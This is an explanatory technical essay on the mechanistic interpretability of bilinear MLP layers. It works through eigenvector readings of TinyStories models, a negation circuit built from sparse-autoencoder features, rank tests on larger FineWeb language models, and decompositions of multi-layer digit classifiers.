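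After the subtraction, most of the leading eigenvectors seemed to have one meaning each. The fourth positive eigenvector responds when an aquatic animal is the subject of a sentence. The second negative one lowers the score in response to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

The top positive eigenvector is somewhat polysemantic. It responds to "love to" and to putting on clothes, which fits because "swim" is the first token of "swimsuit". Both responses depend on the story being set at a pool or near water. The mixture may come partly from the tokenizer, since an output direction for "swim" is used for both words. "Love to" remained after a subtraction meant to remove grammar, perhaps because the eigenvector combines it with the water setting.

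The strongest negative eigenvector is harder to explain, because it lowers the score of "swim" when the earlier text contains words related to swimming. Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern for other output tokens. They suspect that these eigenvectors cancel simple predictions that attention has already made, so that the MLP's more specific predictions can replace them. This is plausible because in one of the one-layer models Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of 12 heads mostly copied, meaning they raised the score of tokens that had already appeared. Such a head would raise "swim" whenever a story had mentioned swimming, even where the next word should be "and".

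A squared term can also offset evidence that would otherwise accumulate. Let s be the amount of swimming vocabulary in the text, and suppose attention adds s to the score for "swim" while the negative eigenvector subtracts 0.1s². The total is 1.6 for s = 2 and 2.5 for s = 5, but 0 for s = 10. The weights would allow a partial test of the researchers' explanation, because an eigenvector that cancels what attention has written should point in much the same direction as the unembedding of "swim". Deleting the eigenvector and checking whether the model then predicts "swim" too often would be a more direct test.

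### Where text came in

Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors from the weights but used text to describe them. They ran the model on stories, collected the passages that activated each eigenvector most, coloured each token by its contribution, and summarised the last few tokens and the broader context separately. These passages show only the strongest activations, so an eigenvector that seems to be about aquatic animals may respond to something else when it activates less strongly. A truncation test showed that a few eigenvectors were enough for most of the digit classifiers' predictions, but the researchers report no such test for this model. They also show eigenvectors for only two output tokens, "swim" and the quotation mark.

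The model is simple enough that one can describe its eigenvectors without running any text through it. For an eigenvector v, one can compute vᵀb for all 4,096 tokens, and vᵀa for the same tokens passed through each of the eight heads. Ranking the tokens by these values gives nine word lists per eigenvector. If aquatic animals also topped those lists, the description would no longer depend on which stories the researchers ran.

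## How does a six-layer TinyStories model handle "not"?

Unembedding directions are not enough for a model with several layers, so Pearce and colleagues took the output directions for their six-layer TinyStories model from sparse autoencoders. In layer 4 they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted word after "not". A circuit here is a group of features that interact to produce another feature.

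### The model and its dictionaries

The model follows the design of Llama 2, with a bilinear layer in place of each SwiGLU. It has about 33 million parameters, a width of 512 and 2,048 neurons in each bilinear layer. The researchers trained it for five epochs on TinyStories, which they first cleaned because about 20% of the original stories are exact duplicates and some contain strings of stray symbols.

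Unlike the one-layer model, the six-layer model normalises the vector that enters each bilinear layer. If it uses Llama 2's method, it divides the vector by its root mean square r, which divides every product in the layer by r². All the interactions at one position in a text then scale by the same factor, so the weights still determine their relative sizes, but their absolute sizes also depend on the text.

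The SAEs on the input and output of the bilinear layers each have 2,048 features, of which 30 are active at a time. To measure the effect of reconstruction errors, the researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones and calculated the relative increase in prediction error. A relative increase of 0.1 would raise a loss of about 1.34 to about 1.47. They plot the increase for every layer on a scale that ends at 0.3. Reconstruction errors also limit the circuit, because the formula below describes the reconstructed input.

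### Rewriting the layer as pairs of features

Each input feature b has a decoder direction f_b, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. If z_b is the feature's activation, the layer's input x is approximately the sum of all z_b f_b. Each output feature a has an encoder direction e_a, and the SAE computes the feature's activation from the dot product of e_a with the layer's output. So e_a can serve as the output direction, with an interaction matrix Qₐ. Substituting the sum for x gives

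output along e_a = xᵀQₐx ≈ Σ_b Σ_c B_abc z_b z_c, with B_abc = f_bᵀ Qₐ f_c

B_abc is one number for each combination of two input features and one output feature. Written out in full, it is

B_abc = Σ_ijk e_ai b_ijk f_bj f_ck

where b_ijk is the layer's weight on the product xⱼxₖ in output dimension i. A pair of different features appears twice in the sum, so it contributes 2B_abc z_b z_c. A feature paired with itself contributes B_abb z_b², its self-interaction.

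Suppose a feature for danger has activation 2, a feature for "not" has activation 3, and their interaction weight is 0.2. The pair adds 2 × 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 to the output feature. If "not" is absent, the pair adds nothing.

Finally, the SAE keeps an output feature only if its value is among the 30 largest at that position, so a feature that receives a positive contribution can still be inactive if 30 others are larger. Pearce and colleagues write this step as a ReLU in their formula, but all their SAEs use the top-30 rule.

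For each output feature, the 2,048 input features form about 2.1 million distinct pairs. At most 30 features are active at any token, so at most 465 of those pairs can contribute. The weights fix the table for all texts, and the features active at each token determine which entries contribute.

### A good thing denied and a bad thing denied

The circuit computes two output features, 1882 and 1179. Their decoder directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975, so the features are in effect two ends of one scale. SAE feature activations are normally zero or positive, so the SAE needs one feature for each end.

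Pearce and colleagues call the two features "not-good" and "not-bad", after the phrases they help to complete. Both are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The not-good feature raises the scores of words such as "good", "safe" and "nice", and the not-bad feature does the same for words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad".

The 12 passages that activate the features most strongly all contain a negation. The not-good feature activates most strongly in gloomy parts of stories, such as when a mother warns that a ladder "was not safe", a lost train "was not happy" or a sick boy never recovers. The not-bad feature activates most strongly in cheerful parts, such as when a bee "would not hurt" a girl or a boy doesn't give up. In three of the not-bad passages, a character doesn't mind something.

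In a gloomy part of a story, gloomy words are likely. Right after "not", though, a gloomy word would make the sentence cheerful. To match the story's mood, a model that predicts the next word well has to flip the sentiment there and make cheerful words more likely.

### The fifteen strongest interactions

The researchers show the 15 largest interactions for the not-good feature. Input features that promote negative words interact strongly and positively with features for negation words. One positive-sentiment feature interacts with the negation features with the opposite sign. The negative-word and negation features have negligible self-interactions, so neither a gloomy context nor a "not" has much effect alone. The researchers compare this pattern to an AND gate, which outputs true only if both inputs are true.

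The researchers are inconsistent about which sentiment feeds the feature. Their figure marks the main sentiment features with blue squares. They first describe these as features that raise negative words, but in the next paragraph they call one of them "a positive sentiment feature". The appendix table, which lists 13 input features grouped by the names the researchers gave them, shows that the first description is right.

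| Kind of feature | Names given by Pearce and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Bad events, risks and moods | crashing and breaking; dangerous actions; nervous / worried; negative attribute; a bad turn; bad ending |
| Inability | inability to do something / failure; inability to perform physical actions |
| Negation | negation of attribute |
| Good moods and outcomes | being positive; positive ending; avoiding bad things |
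| None of these | body parts |

Most of the names are negative, which also fits the stories about the unsafe ladder and the sick boy.

The names don't fully match the figure. The researchers describe several negation features and one positive feature, but only one name in the list mentions negation, and at least two are positive. The name "dangerous actions" may also be incomplete. All three example passages for that feature contain a prohibition, such as a warning not to touch the fish, so it may respond to "not" and "can't" as much as to danger.

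A pair of features also contributes only if both are active on the same token. The top passages for "crashing and breaking" describe a car hitting a bird, an egg tapped too hard and a collision with a rock. This feature can help after "not" only if it is still active there, perhaps because attention has carried the information forward. One can't tell from the weights how often this happens. Pearce and colleagues note that one can study the statistics of pairs that are active together, but they give none for this circuit.

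### Why an AND has a positive and a negative eigenvalue

Let s be the amount of bad sentiment at a token and n the amount of negation. The simplest AND that a bilinear layer can compute is their product, which can be rewritten as a difference of two squares:

s n = ½((s + n)/√2)² − ½((s − n)/√2)²

This is the eigendecomposition of a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the off-diagonal entries. The eigenvector with eigenvalue ½ points along the sum of the two inputs, and the one with eigenvalue −½ points along their difference. An AND of strength g has eigenvalues g/2 and −g/2.

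The not-good feature's interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Rounding both to 0.64 gives g = 1.28 and the following activations.

| Context | s | n | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy, no negation | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Neutral, with negation | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Gloomy, with negation | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
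| Cheerful, with negation | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.28 | −1.28 |

In the first two rows the eigenvectors' contributions cancel, as Pearce and colleagues describe for a sentiment feature on its own. The last row suggests how the model could use one product for both output features. If their encoder directions are as nearly opposite as their decoder directions, a total of −1.28 for not-good means a total of about 1.28 for not-bad. The encoder directions probably are that close to opposite, because Pearce and colleagues started each encoder as a copy of its decoder, but they describe only the not-good feature's interactions.

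The small difference between 0.62 and 0.66 suggests that the sentiment and negation directions are almost perpendicular. If they are unit vectors with cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are g(1 + c)/2 and −g(1 − c)/2, and the measured values give g = 1.28 and c ≈ −0.03.

The same geometry explains the missing self-interactions. Suppose a sentiment feature has cosine similarity 0.4 with both eigenvectors, while a negation feature has similarity 0.4 with the positive one and −0.4 with the negative one. Their interaction is 0.62 × 0.16 + 0.66 × 0.16 ≈ 0.2. Each feature's self-interaction is 0.62 × 0.16 − 0.66 × 0.16 ≈ −0.006.

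But the eigenvalues alone don't show that the layer combines sentiment with negation. Any matrix with one positive and one negative eigenvalue computes a product of two linear functions, since

λp² − μq² = (√λ p + √μ q)(√λ p − √μ q)

for positive λ and μ. The evidence for the meaning of the two factors comes from a plot of the input features against the two eigenvectors, where the features form clusters. The researchers added two reference directions to the plot. One is the unembedding direction of "bad" minus that of "good", which comes from the weights. The other is the layer's input when the model reads "not" at the start of a text, which takes one short run of the model. Both land among the clusters, which supports the reading in terms of sentiment and negation.

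The clusters also help interpret the SAE. Dictionaries often split one concept into several features, which is called feature splitting. Here, negative content is split among features for crashes, worries, dirt and sad endings. In their online summary, Pearce and colleagues argue that eigenvectors partly resolve this problem by finding the structure these features share. For this circuit, two directions replace a list of 15 interactions.

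A single bilinear neuron also computes a product of two linear functions, so the circuit could be one neuron out of 2,048, with sentiment on one side and negation on the other, or the sum of many. The researchers don't say which. Inspecting the weights would settle this directly. It matters because a circuit inside a single neuron could be found without combining neurons into an interaction matrix.

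### How unusual are 0.62 and −0.66?

For comparison, the researchers plotted the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix whose entries are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. They don't give the range of these eigenvalues, but we can estimate it. The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix of size d lie roughly between −2σ√d and 2σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation of its entries. The researchers report a standard deviation of 0.004 for typical interactions between different features. If the entries of the 512 by 512 interaction matrix vary by about as much, as they would if the features pointed in random directions, the range is roughly −0.18 to 0.18. The two outliers are more than three times as large as the limits of this range.

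Under the same assumption, the squares of all 512 eigenvalues would add up to roughly 4.2. The two outliers would contribute about a fifth of that total (0.82). The other 510 eigenvalues are each small, but together they would make up the remaining four-fifths.

A random matrix is also an easy baseline to beat, since training nearly always concentrates weights in some directions. Many other output features in these models are close to low-rank, so the shape of the spectrum doesn't distinguish the negation feature.

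### How well two eigenvectors predict the feature

Pearce and colleagues measured the correlation on real text between the not-good feature's activation and the sum of the two eigenvector activations. It was 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active, though their wording leaves it unclear whether the 0.66 also covers only active inputs. They call this a good correlation, particularly for large activations.

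The best straight-line fit explains about 58% of the variance when the correlation is 0.76, and 44% when it is 0.66. Two eigenvectors therefore capture the feature's main tendency but miss a large part of its variation. Much of the rest must come from the other 510 eigenvectors, which could contain conditions that the AND leaves out, such as whether the sentence is about an object or a person. Normalisation also adds some error because it changes the scale from token to token.

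Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. An approximation that was always half the true activation would have a correlation of 1 with it, yet it could drop the feature out of the top 30 and switch it off. To show that the two eigenvectors are enough, one would have to replace the feature's value with the approximation and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

### What a gradient would show

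Most methods for tracing circuits between SAE features use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when one input changes slightly. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes one such method, sparse feature circuits. Researchers estimate each feature's indirect effect on the model's output, keep those with effects above a threshold, and remove the rest to check that the output stays the same.

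A linear estimate can overstate the output of the AND. For the output 1.28sn, with sentiment s and negation n both equal to 1, the gradient with respect to each feature is 1.28. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore credits each feature with 1.28, for a total of 2.56, twice the true output. This doubling occurs in every bilinear layer without biases, because the gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx. Averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the actual input corrects the doubling and gives each feature 0.64.

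Now take a different layer that computes 0.64s² + 0.64n², where sentiment and negation act independently. At the same input it also outputs 1.28, and both kinds of attribution give the same numbers as before. Telling the layers apart by their outputs or attributions requires another input, such as s = 1 and n = 0, where the AND outputs 0 and the other layer outputs 0.64. The interaction matrix distinguishes them without any input, because the AND has its weight off the diagonal and the other layer has it on the diagonal.

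This is an advantage for a single layer, but gradients can trace an effect through attention and all later layers to the final prediction, which an interaction matrix for one layer can't do. The sparse-feature method also ends with a test on the model itself, while Pearce and colleagues report no such test for the negation circuit.

### One chosen example, without an intervention

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit but don't say how many output features they looked through to find it. The example shows that their method can find a readable circuit in a six-layer model, but not how often it would. The analysis also used text twice, first to train the SAEs and then to name their features from the passages that activate them most.

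The circuit covers one of the six layers. It doesn't explain how the model builds a feature for danger or worry from earlier words, or how attention brings that information to the position of "not". It also doesn't include the later layers, which could strengthen or cancel the not-good feature's effect on the next word.

Other researchers have combined similar readings with interventions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a language model's own weights to predict which tokens an SAE feature recognises and promotes, and how the feature changes attention. It then tests such predictions by changing the feature and observing the result. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) steers multilingual language models with negation features. It ranks SAE features by how much more active they are on negative sentences than on positive ones. It then sums the decoder directions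 of the top features, weighted by that difference, and adds the result to the model's internal vector.

Either approach would suit the six-layer model. One could add the "negation of attribute" direction just after "the ladder was" and see whether the not-good feature activates in a gloomy story and the not-bad feature in a cheerful one. One could also delete the two eigenvector terms and check whether "safe" becomes less likely after "not" in the ladder story while predictions elsewhere stay the same. One of the passages for "negation of attribute" is a harder case. In it, an excited boy learns that something "wasn't just" a strange big box. The context is cheerful and the sentence contains a negation, so the circuit should raise the scores of bad words, but the word after "wasn't" is "just".

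## Are the interactions in larger language models low-rank?

Pearce and colleagues picked the negation circuit by hand, so it can't show whether output features are usually this simple. They therefore tested many output features, without interpreting them, by measuring how well a few eigenvectors predict each feature's activation on real text.

This test uses two models larger than the TinyStories model, both trained on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb. They follow the designs of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, but with bilinear MLPs. The first has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the second has 16 layers and 335 million. These parameter counts fit GPT-2's widths of 768 and 1,024, so each output feature would have up to that many eigenvectors.

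Pearce and colleagues conclude that weight-based interpretability is viable "even for large language models". But Tarasov and colleagues say today's production models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, at least 30 times as many as the larger FineWeb model.

### How the test works

The SAE's encoder direction for a feature serves as the output direction, which gives an interaction matrix Q. Apart from a possible constant, which doesn't affect a correlation, the feature's value before the SAE applies its top-30 rule is exactly xᵀQx, where x is the layer's input at that token. The approximation keeps only the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues:

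approximation = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + … + λₖ(vₖᵀx)²

The researchers ran the model on text, recorded the feature's value and its approximation at each token, and calculated the correlation between the two. The test needs no SAE on the layer's input, so errors in reconstructing the input don't affect it. Text is still needed to learn the output features and to measure the correlation.

The main results cover only the tokens on which a feature is active. In a dictionary of 4,096 features with 30 active per token, the average feature is active on 0.7% of tokens. On the rest, its value is not among the 30 largest, so the SAE discards it. Pearce and colleagues also calculated correlations over all tokens, using the values before this cutoff. These correlations are generally lower because they depend mostly on the small values that the SAE discards.

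Testing only active tokens makes sense if the aim is to explain what activates a feature, but it can't reveal false positives, where the approximation is large and the real feature is off. These are a real possibility, since the leading eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to 4s, and the network probably used a negative eigenvector to correct this. If truncation removes a similar correction, the approximation could fit well on the active tokens and still be large on thousands of others. The correlation over all tokens is the only published result that would reflect such errors, and it is lower than the correlation over active tokens.

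### One or two eigenvectors

In the FineWeb models, the correlation between the single-eigenvector approximation and the true value on active tokens averaged 0.67 over the output features. It rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, 69% of features had a correlation above 0.75. Pearce and colleagues also plotted the approximation against the true value for nine randomly chosen features, and it often followed the large activations well.

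A correlation of 0.75 means that the best straight-line fit from the approximation explains only 56% of the variance in a feature's active values, since 0.75 squared is 0.56. The typical remaining error is 0.66 times the standard deviation of those values. For example, if a feature's active values average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, guessing 5 every time would typically be off by 1, while the fit would typically be off by 0.66. Explaining 90% of the variance would take a correlation of 0.95.

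It is still far more than a matrix without any structure would give. If the components of x were independent, normally distributed and of variance 1, the term λ(vᵀx)² would have variance 2λ², and the correlation r between the approximation and the full output would satisfy

r² = (sum of λ² over the eigenvectors kept) / (sum of λ² over all eigenvectors)

In a random symmetric matrix of width 1,024, the squares of the two outermost eigenvalues make up about 0.8% of the sum of all the squares, which gives a correlation of about 0.09 for normally distributed inputs. Real inputs aren't normally distributed, so this comparison is rough. Running the same test with random output directions in the trained model would be a better baseline, but Pearce and colleagues don't report one.

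The negation feature from the TinyStories model reached 0.76 on active tokens with two eigenvectors, and most of the FineWeb features fit about as well or better. The researchers may have chosen the negation circuit for its meaning, but it wasn't unusually low-rank by this measure.

### The same layer, five dictionaries

The results depend heavily on how long the SAE has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of the MLP at layer 12 of the larger FineWeb model, each for twice as long as the one before. Their dictionaries were 16 times as wide as the activations, compared with four times in the researchers' other work. The researchers then approximated every feature with two eigenvectors and calculated the correlations over 100,000 activations. They left out features that were active fewer than ten times, of which there were fewer than 1,000.

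| Relative training time | Mean correlation | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

The mean correlation more than tripled, while the two usual measures of SAE quality changed by about 10%. In the SAEs with the least training, the correlations had two peaks, so some features fitted well and others hardly at all. If the peaks had been at 0 and 0.8, for example, about one feature in five would have been at the higher peak to give the mean of 0.17. The two peaks disappeared with longer training, which Pearce and colleagues interpret as some form of convergence. But the mean still rose by 0.07 in the last doubling of training, so it had not levelled off.

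The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, so the change from 0.17 to 0.59 comes entirely from the SAEs. A low correlation in another layer therefore wouldn't show that the layer's computation is complicated, because the SAE might only have needed more training.

This may also explain a gap between the two sets of results. Even the SAE with the most training reached only 0.59 with two eigenvectors, while the main test reached 0.67 with one. A wider dictionary spreads the same text over more features, so each feature gets less training. The gap could also come from the choice of layer or from a difference in which tokens each test included.

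### Why longer training might help

The most favourable explanation is that the layer computes certain outputs with a few eigenvectors, and that an SAE needs enough training to find those outputs. The interaction matrix is linear in the output direction, so if an encoder direction is the sum of a good direction g and an error h, its matrix is Q_g + Q_h. The error would typically combine thousands of neurons in haphazard proportions, so Q_h would have many small eigenvalues.

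Suppose Q_g has only two nonzero eigenvalues, whose squares sum to 1, and the squared eigenvalues of Q_h sum to 2. By the formula above, two eigenvectors would give a correlation of roughly 0.58. If further training reduced the sum for Q_h to 0.5, the correlation would rise to about 0.82, although nothing in the layer had changed.

Pearce and colleagues found that how often a feature is active is mostly uncorrelated with how well two eigenvectors approximate it. This counts against the simplest version of this account, in which the poorly approximated features are just the rarely active ones, which receive the fewest updates in training.

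A second possibility is that longer training simply produces features with a wider range of activations, which would raise the correlation even if the errors stayed the same size. Suppose a feature's active values equal the approximation plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.45 if the approximation has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.89 if it has a standard deviation of 2. The eigenvalues could help separate the two explanations, since they would become more concentrated with training only if the output directions had improved.

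Whatever the cause, the problem barely showed in the reconstruction error. In a more extreme case, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in Pythia-70m, a small open language model, as in an untrained copy of it. An untrained model has learned nothing, so good reconstruction can't show that an SAE has found what a model learned. Belrose and Rigg likewise write that nobody understands how far SAE features reflect the model and how far they reflect the data. A rank test could help because it checks the features against the layer's weights.

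### What the dictionary leaves out

Loss recovered is usually defined as the share of the increase in loss from deleting the layer's output that is avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. Even the SAE with the most training scores 0.66, so it misses about a third of what the layer contributes to prediction. Its reconstruction error is lower, at 0.15, so the part it misses must matter more for prediction than its size suggests.

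The correlations describe only features that the SAE found. The missing third might be just as low-rank and only need a larger dictionary. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct outputs from a few active features, and it may be worst at the outputs that the layer builds from many small interactions. In that case, the tested features would make the layer seem more low-rank than it is.

### A good prediction from a matrix that isn't low-rank

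Pearce and colleagues write that the features are "surprisingly low-rank". Strictly, rank is a property of the weights, so a correlation on text doesn't measure it. One eigenvector can predict a feature's large activations well even when the interaction matrix has hundreds of eigenvalues that matter.

A single eigenvector can produce almost all of a large activation even when it accounts for less than half of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Suppose a matrix has one eigenvalue of 1, 250 of 0.05 and 250 of −0.05, so the leading eigenvector accounts for 44% of that sum. On a token where every component vᵢᵀx is about 1 in size, the leading eigenvector contributes about 1 to the output. The other 500 contributions nearly cancel on average, but their sum varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the leading eigenvector alone predicts the output poorly on such tokens. On a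 token with v₁ᵀx = 5, the leading eigenvector contributes 25, while the sum of the others still varies by only about 1.6.

The negation feature seems to be of this kind. By the earlier rough estimate, its two outlying eigenvalues make up a fifth of the sum of squares, which would predict a correlation of 0.44 on normally distributed inputs, but the measured correlation was 0.66. Real text apparently lines up with the leading eigenvectors more than random inputs would, as expected if training shaped the weights to fit the text. The approximation could therefore be much worse on unusual text, where the many small eigenvalues would matter more.

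At the end of their test, Pearce and colleagues conclude more carefully that the interactions behind large activations are low-rank. Their evidence supports this version moderately well. Establishing the stronger version would require the eigenvalues of every feature's matrix. Once the SAE exists, computing them requires no text and takes about a second for a matrix of width 1,024. The paper shows the complete spectrum of only one language-model feature, the one for negation.

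Correlation ignores scale, so the test also doesn't show how much of an activation the top eigenvectors produce, as with the negation feature. Reporting the ratio of the approximation to the true value would show this, as would putting the approximation back into the model and measuring the loss. The researchers ran a similar check on their digit classifiers, measuring accuracy after truncating them.

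### Few directions need not be readable ones

The test doesn't measure whether a person can understand the eigenvectors. A matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue could have an eigenvector that responds both to recipes and to legal contracts. That eigenvector alone would predict the feature perfectly, but its meaning would still be unclear. Pearce and colleagues claim only that low rank could make interpretation easier, and they describe no individual eigenvector from either FineWeb model.

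A feature can also fail the test and still be easy to read. For example, a feature might respond to any of the seven days of the week, using a separate eigenvector for each day, with eigenvalues of slightly different sizes. Two eigenvectors would approximate it badly, but a reader could describe all seven in a minute. Low rank limits how much there is to read, which matters when a dictionary has thousands of features, but it doesn't determine whether each eigenvector makes sense.

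### Later work on rank

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on a bilinear language model. An August survey by Tarasov and colleagues lists only three substantive works that use tensors to interpret language models. One is the bilinear MLP paper. Another, TensorLens, rewrites an entire ordinary transformer as a single tensor that changes with the input, so there is no fixed matrix whose rank one could measure.

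*PolySAE* (2026) builds low-rank interactions into the SAE. Its decoder adds products of features to the usual weighted sum, and a low-rank factorisation limits the extra parameters to about 3% for GPT-2 small. On four language models, the largest being Gemma-2-2B, this improved F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) by an average of 8% at a similar reconstruction error. The interaction weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often features occur together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. This suggests that a low-rank set of interactions can capture something useful about language beyond co-occurrence. But the design imposes the low rank, and the weights come from fitting activations, so we can't infer what rank a model's own MLPs would have.

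Attention provides more direct evidence about rank. An ordinary attention head scores a pair of tokens with vectors x and y as xᵀMy, where M is a fixed matrix. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, reduced these matrices in trained language models to short numerical profiles and found that the profiles cluster near those of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, like the table of a single bilinear neuron. Its symmetric part generally has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, as the negation feature does.

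This makes it more plausible that training favours simple interactions in language models generally, but the result doesn't transfer directly to MLPs. Attention compares two different vectors, so the antisymmetric part of M affects the score, whereas in a bilinear MLP it cancels. An attention head's matrix also has limited rank by design, because the head first compresses both vectors to a small width. An MLP's interaction matrix sums contributions from thousands of neurons and can have full rank.

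Researchers have since trained larger bilinear language models without examining their spectra. For *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs trained 500-million-parameter models, including one that combines bilinear MLPs with bilinear attention. It needed about 4% more batches than a conventional model to reach the same loss, and Riggs left interpreting it for later. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention on The Pile, a large text collection, and compared 101 checkpoints to track how its overall function changed during training. They did not measure how many eigenvectors it needed.

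Their similarity measure could nevertheless be applied to rank. It compares two polynomial networks by their average agreement on normally distributed inputs, which it calculates exactly from the weights. For two interaction matrices A and B without biases, that average is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = tr(A) tr(B) + 2 tr(AB)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With the full matrix as A and its truncated version as B, the formula gives a data-free score for how much of the function the top eigenvectors preserve. Comparing that score with the correlation on real text, feature by feature, would separate low rank in the weights from low rank on the inputs a model usually sees. Riggs has released the trained 500-million-parameter models, so a researcher could try both measurements at that size after training SAEs on their MLP outputs.

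## Do the readings carry over to deeper networks and other tasks?

Every result so far concerns one bilinear layer at a time, even in the 16-layer language model. Much of what a deep network does depends on one layer's output feeding the next, which the single-layer formula doesn't cover. Researchers have tried to read stacks of bilinear layers in two small image classifiers, and have applied the eigenvector method to an agent that plays a maze game.

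### Eigenvectors of eigenvectors

In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with two bilinear layers of width 300 and decomposed it backwards from the output. The unembedding direction of the digit 6 gives an interaction matrix for the second layer. The matrix's eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ split the score for 6 into a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢᵀh)². This is the same calculation as for one layer, except that h is now the output of the first bilinear layer, so vᵢ can't be drawn as a picture by multiplying it with the embedding.

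The number vᵢᵀh is the first layer's value along the direction vᵢ, which makes vᵢ an output direction for the first layer. It has its own interaction matrix, with eigenvectors aᵢⱼ and eigenvalues μᵢⱼ. Substituting gives

score = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (aᵢⱼᵀx)²)²

where x is the embedded image. Each aᵢⱼ projects to a pixel picture as before. The formula is exact and deriving it takes no images.

The signs are harder to interpret than in a one-layer network, where a positive eigenvalue always means evidence for the digit. In the formula above, only λᵢ shows whether a term raises or lowers the score. Replacing vᵢ with −vᵢ reverses the sign of every μᵢⱼ in that term, but the outer square leaves the score unchanged. Within a term, the signs of the μᵢⱼ show which patterns cancel one another.

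### Sharp strokes and vague look-alikes

For most digits, Pearce and colleagues found one prominent positive eigenvalue (P) and one prominent negative eigenvalue (N) in the second layer. They show the pictures for 6 and 9 and report the same pattern for the other digits. For 6, one group of pictures under P has sharp lines that belong to a 6, and the group with the opposite sign has vague shapes that don't look like a 6. Under N, one group has sharp lines that a 6 lacks, and the group with the opposite sign has vague shapes that resemble a 6.

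They suggest that this arrangement separates true 6s from digits that merely resemble them. A look-alike matches the vague 6 shapes under N, which lowers the score, but matches few of the sharp lines under P. A true 6 matches the sharp lines strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. Someone who saw only the vague 6 shapes would probably think that matching them raises the score rather than lowers it.

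This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two terms combine. P and N have eigenvalues of 1 and −1, and each input matches the four groups of pictures by the amounts shown.

| Input | Sharp 6 lines | Vague 6 shapes | Sharp non-6 lines | Vague non-6 shapes | P term | N term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Look-alike | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
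| Clear 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −9 | −8 |
| Blurred 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The P term is the square of (sharp 6 lines minus vague non-6 shapes), and the N term is minus the square of (sharp non-6 lines minus vague 6 shapes). Their sum is a difference of squares, so it factors into a product, as with the negation circuit's two eigenvectors. One factor is all the 6 evidence minus all the non-6 evidence, and the other is all the sharp evidence minus all the vague evidence. If the descriptions of the pictures are right, the network therefore multiplies a measure of how much the image looks like a 6 by a measure of how sharp its lines are.

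The last row of the table is a side effect of that product. A blurred 2 produces two negative values, whose product is positive, so the blur raises the score for 6. The network may still read the image correctly, because the blur may raise the score for 2 by more and the smaller eigenvalues may correct the error. Running the network on blurred digits and recording the two terms would test both this prediction and the researchers' hypothesized explanation. They report no accuracy for the two-layer network and no truncation test.

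### Why the tree grows so fast

The decomposition forms a tree. Each digit has 300 second-layer eigenvectors, and each of these has 300 first-layer eigenvectors, for a total of 90,000. A third layer would bring the total to 27 million. In general, the total is the width raised to the power of the number of layers. Pearce and colleagues think the full tree is unlikely to help with very large models or with realistic ones that include attention, though it may be useful for studying small MLP-only networks.

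Most of this tree is repetition, because it describes the same 300 first-layer outputs again for every digit and every second-layer eigenvector. For a single digit, those 90,000 eigenvectors contain 27 million numbers, but the first layer they describe has at most 270,000 weights.

An analyst could follow only the largest branches. Two second-layer eigenvectors with ten first-layer eigenvectors each would give 20 pictures per digit. However, the eigenvalue λᵢ doesn't measure how large the first layer's output along vᵢ usually is, so choosing branches well requires information about both layers.

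### Ranking directions by their effect on the whole network

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tree with one list of directions for each bond, the connection between one layer and the next. The algorithm starts at the input and rewrites each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and equally strong, passing the leftover scaling to the next layer. It then works back from the output, calculating how strongly each direction at each bond affects the whole network, and finally deletes the weakest directions.

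The computation grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. Width is the harder limit, since time grows with its fourth power and memory with its cube. At a width of 4,096, one table with width-cubed entries would hold about 69 billion numbers.

They applied this to a classifier with three bilinear layers of width 256, trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits that is harder than MNIST. They turned the images grey and added noise during training. A constant input of 1 supplies the layers' biases. The network normalises its internal values with a single average that can be folded into the weights after training, which keeps the algebra exact. The normalisation in the six-layer TinyStories model does not, because it depends on the text.

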